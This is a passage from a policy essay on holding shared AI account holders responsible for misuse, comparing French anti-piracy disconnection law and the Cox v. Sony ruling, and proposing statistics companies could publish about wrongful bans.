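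But a holder may know nothing about an offence and have little power to prevent it. He may be working in another city, and a woman who owns a phone may be unable to stop her husband from using it. A duty to supervise can also become an excuse to read everyone's messages. In the Dhaka study, 16 of the 21 participants described parents, partners or other relatives inspecting their phones, and making the holder responsible would give those relatives another reason to do so.

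In 2009, France passed a law requiring internet subscribers to make sure nobody used their connections to infringe copyright. An administrative body could suspend a subscriber's internet for between two months and a year, during which they couldn't sign up with another provider. Subscribers could avoid a penalty if they had installed approved security software or if an intruder had used the connection. The listed exceptions didn't cover people the subscriber had allowed to go online, such as a wife or son who downloaded music, and OpenAI's appeal form has a similar gap.

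France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, struck down these powers before they took effect (*Decision no. 2009-580 DC of 10 June 2009*, 2009). It objected that a body other than a court could restrict internet access for subscribers and the people they allowed to use it. It also found that requiring subscribers to prove that someone else had fraudulently used their connection created a presumption of guilt. But it did not reject the duty to supervise a connection, which it considered clear enough.

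France could therefore still penalise subscribers for negligence, but through the courts. In 2012, a court in Belfort fined a man 150 euros even though he said his wife had downloaded the songs, according to Expatica's *French man fined for illegally downloading Rihanna songs*. EFF, an American digital rights group that opposed the law, quoted a French journalist who explained that the man had incriminated himself by saying he knew about the downloads and hadn't stopped them. The court did not suspend his internet access.

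Disconnection directly affects everyone at home, while a fine falls mainly on the account holder, though his family may feel the cost. AI companies can't fine their users, so they have no equivalent of the Belfort penalty. Closing a father's account to hold him responsible also penalises the wife and children who share it.

French courts hardly ever used disconnection. By July 2013, the authorities had sent more than two million messages about illegal downloading, but a court had suspended only one subscriber's access, for 15 days, alongside a 600-euro fine. The government then abolished disconnection as a penalty for negligence (Blocman, 2013, *Illegal Downloading*). Courts could still suspend access for up to a year if they convicted someone of copyright infringement itself.

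The warnings continued, but on 30 April 2026 France's highest administrative court ruled that the system broke EU law, partly because officials could link a subscriber's identity to the pirated works a third time without independent authorisation. They may still make this link without it for the first two warnings, according to the Conseil d'État's *Protecting copyright from piracy*. So even a system that only warns people needs privacy limits on what it records about them.

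### Cox v. Sony

The American case concerned the internet provider's responsibility rather than the subscriber's. Sony and other music companies argued that Cox had contributed to piracy by continuing to serve people who had been repeatedly accused of it. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. An appeals court upheld part of the verdict but threw out that amount, so damages had to be decided again.

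Cox Communications (2024) argued that this would force providers to disconnect whole households because of a guest's downloads. It said the music companies had won by arguing that it should have cut off 57,000 connections after a second accusation. If each connection served 2.5 people, that would have disconnected about 140,000 people. The number could have been much higher because some connections belonged to institutions.

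When Justice Elena Kagan suggested that notices sometimes identified an individual, Rosenkranz replied that even in a household, "You still don't know who the individual is." He was right that the address alone didn't identify anyone, but a provider could still ask the household to stop, as Cox's warnings did.

On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, meaning it either encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve customers while knowing that some would infringe wasn't enough. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann expects the ruling to make it much harder to sue providers over what their customers do.

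The court's ruling removed much of the legal pressure on providers to disconnect a family for one member's offence, but providers may still disconnect subscribers under their own rules. The court didn't decide whether disconnecting a family for this reason is fair.

Providers may now do too little. Barrett had asked Rosenkranz why Cox would send notices if it won. Sotomayor agreed that Cox wasn't liable, but warned that providers no longer faced any realistic chance of liability and so had little reason to maintain their repeat-infringer policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). AI companies might likewise become careless about misuse if nobody held them responsible.

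The comparison with AI has limits. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to matter when people use generative AI to infringe copyright, but the ruling doesn't settle liability for fraud or violence. A chatbot also writes the answers, so its developer is more closely involved in a harmful exchange than an internet provider that carries data. The developer can refuse to continue the exchange. Losing access to a chatbot is usually less serious than losing internet access, so an AI company may need less evidence before suspending someone.

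The French and American experience supports holding account holders responsible to a limited extent. It seems fair to expect a father to act once a clear warning has reached him, and to restrict his account if the same offence continues. It is harder to justify treating him as the fraudster, or banning his wife and children from opening their own accounts.

### Measurements that companies could publish

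The most useful statistic would be the share of bans in each region that are wrong. A random audit like the one described earlier could estimate it if the sample from each region were large enough. For example, if 4% of bans were wrong in South Asia and 2% in Europe, the company would need to audit about 1,140 bans from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Companies could also estimate how many people each ban affects. The simplest method is to ask banned account holders how many others regularly used the account. Many would hesitate to answer honestly because OpenAI forbids sharing, so the company would have to promise not to hold the answer against them. Some would still exaggerate to gain sympathy. A survey of randomly chosen users who haven't lost access would be a useful comparison, although accounts with more users are probably more likely to be banned.

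Time to restoration is easier to measure, but a company could make it look better by counting only the accounts it restored. Suppose an audit finds 100 wrongful bans, and the company had reversed only 40 of them, all within three days. Its average would be three days or less, although the other 60 accounts were still banned. Publishing the share of all known wrongful bans reversed within a day, a week and a month would be more informative.

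Multiplying the number of people affected by the days each person lost would show the effect of sharing more clearly. If 1,000 accounts are wrongly banned for 12 days each and each has one user, people lose 12,000 days of access. If each account has an average of 2.5 users, they lose 30,000 days. OpenAI could include this measure in its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027.
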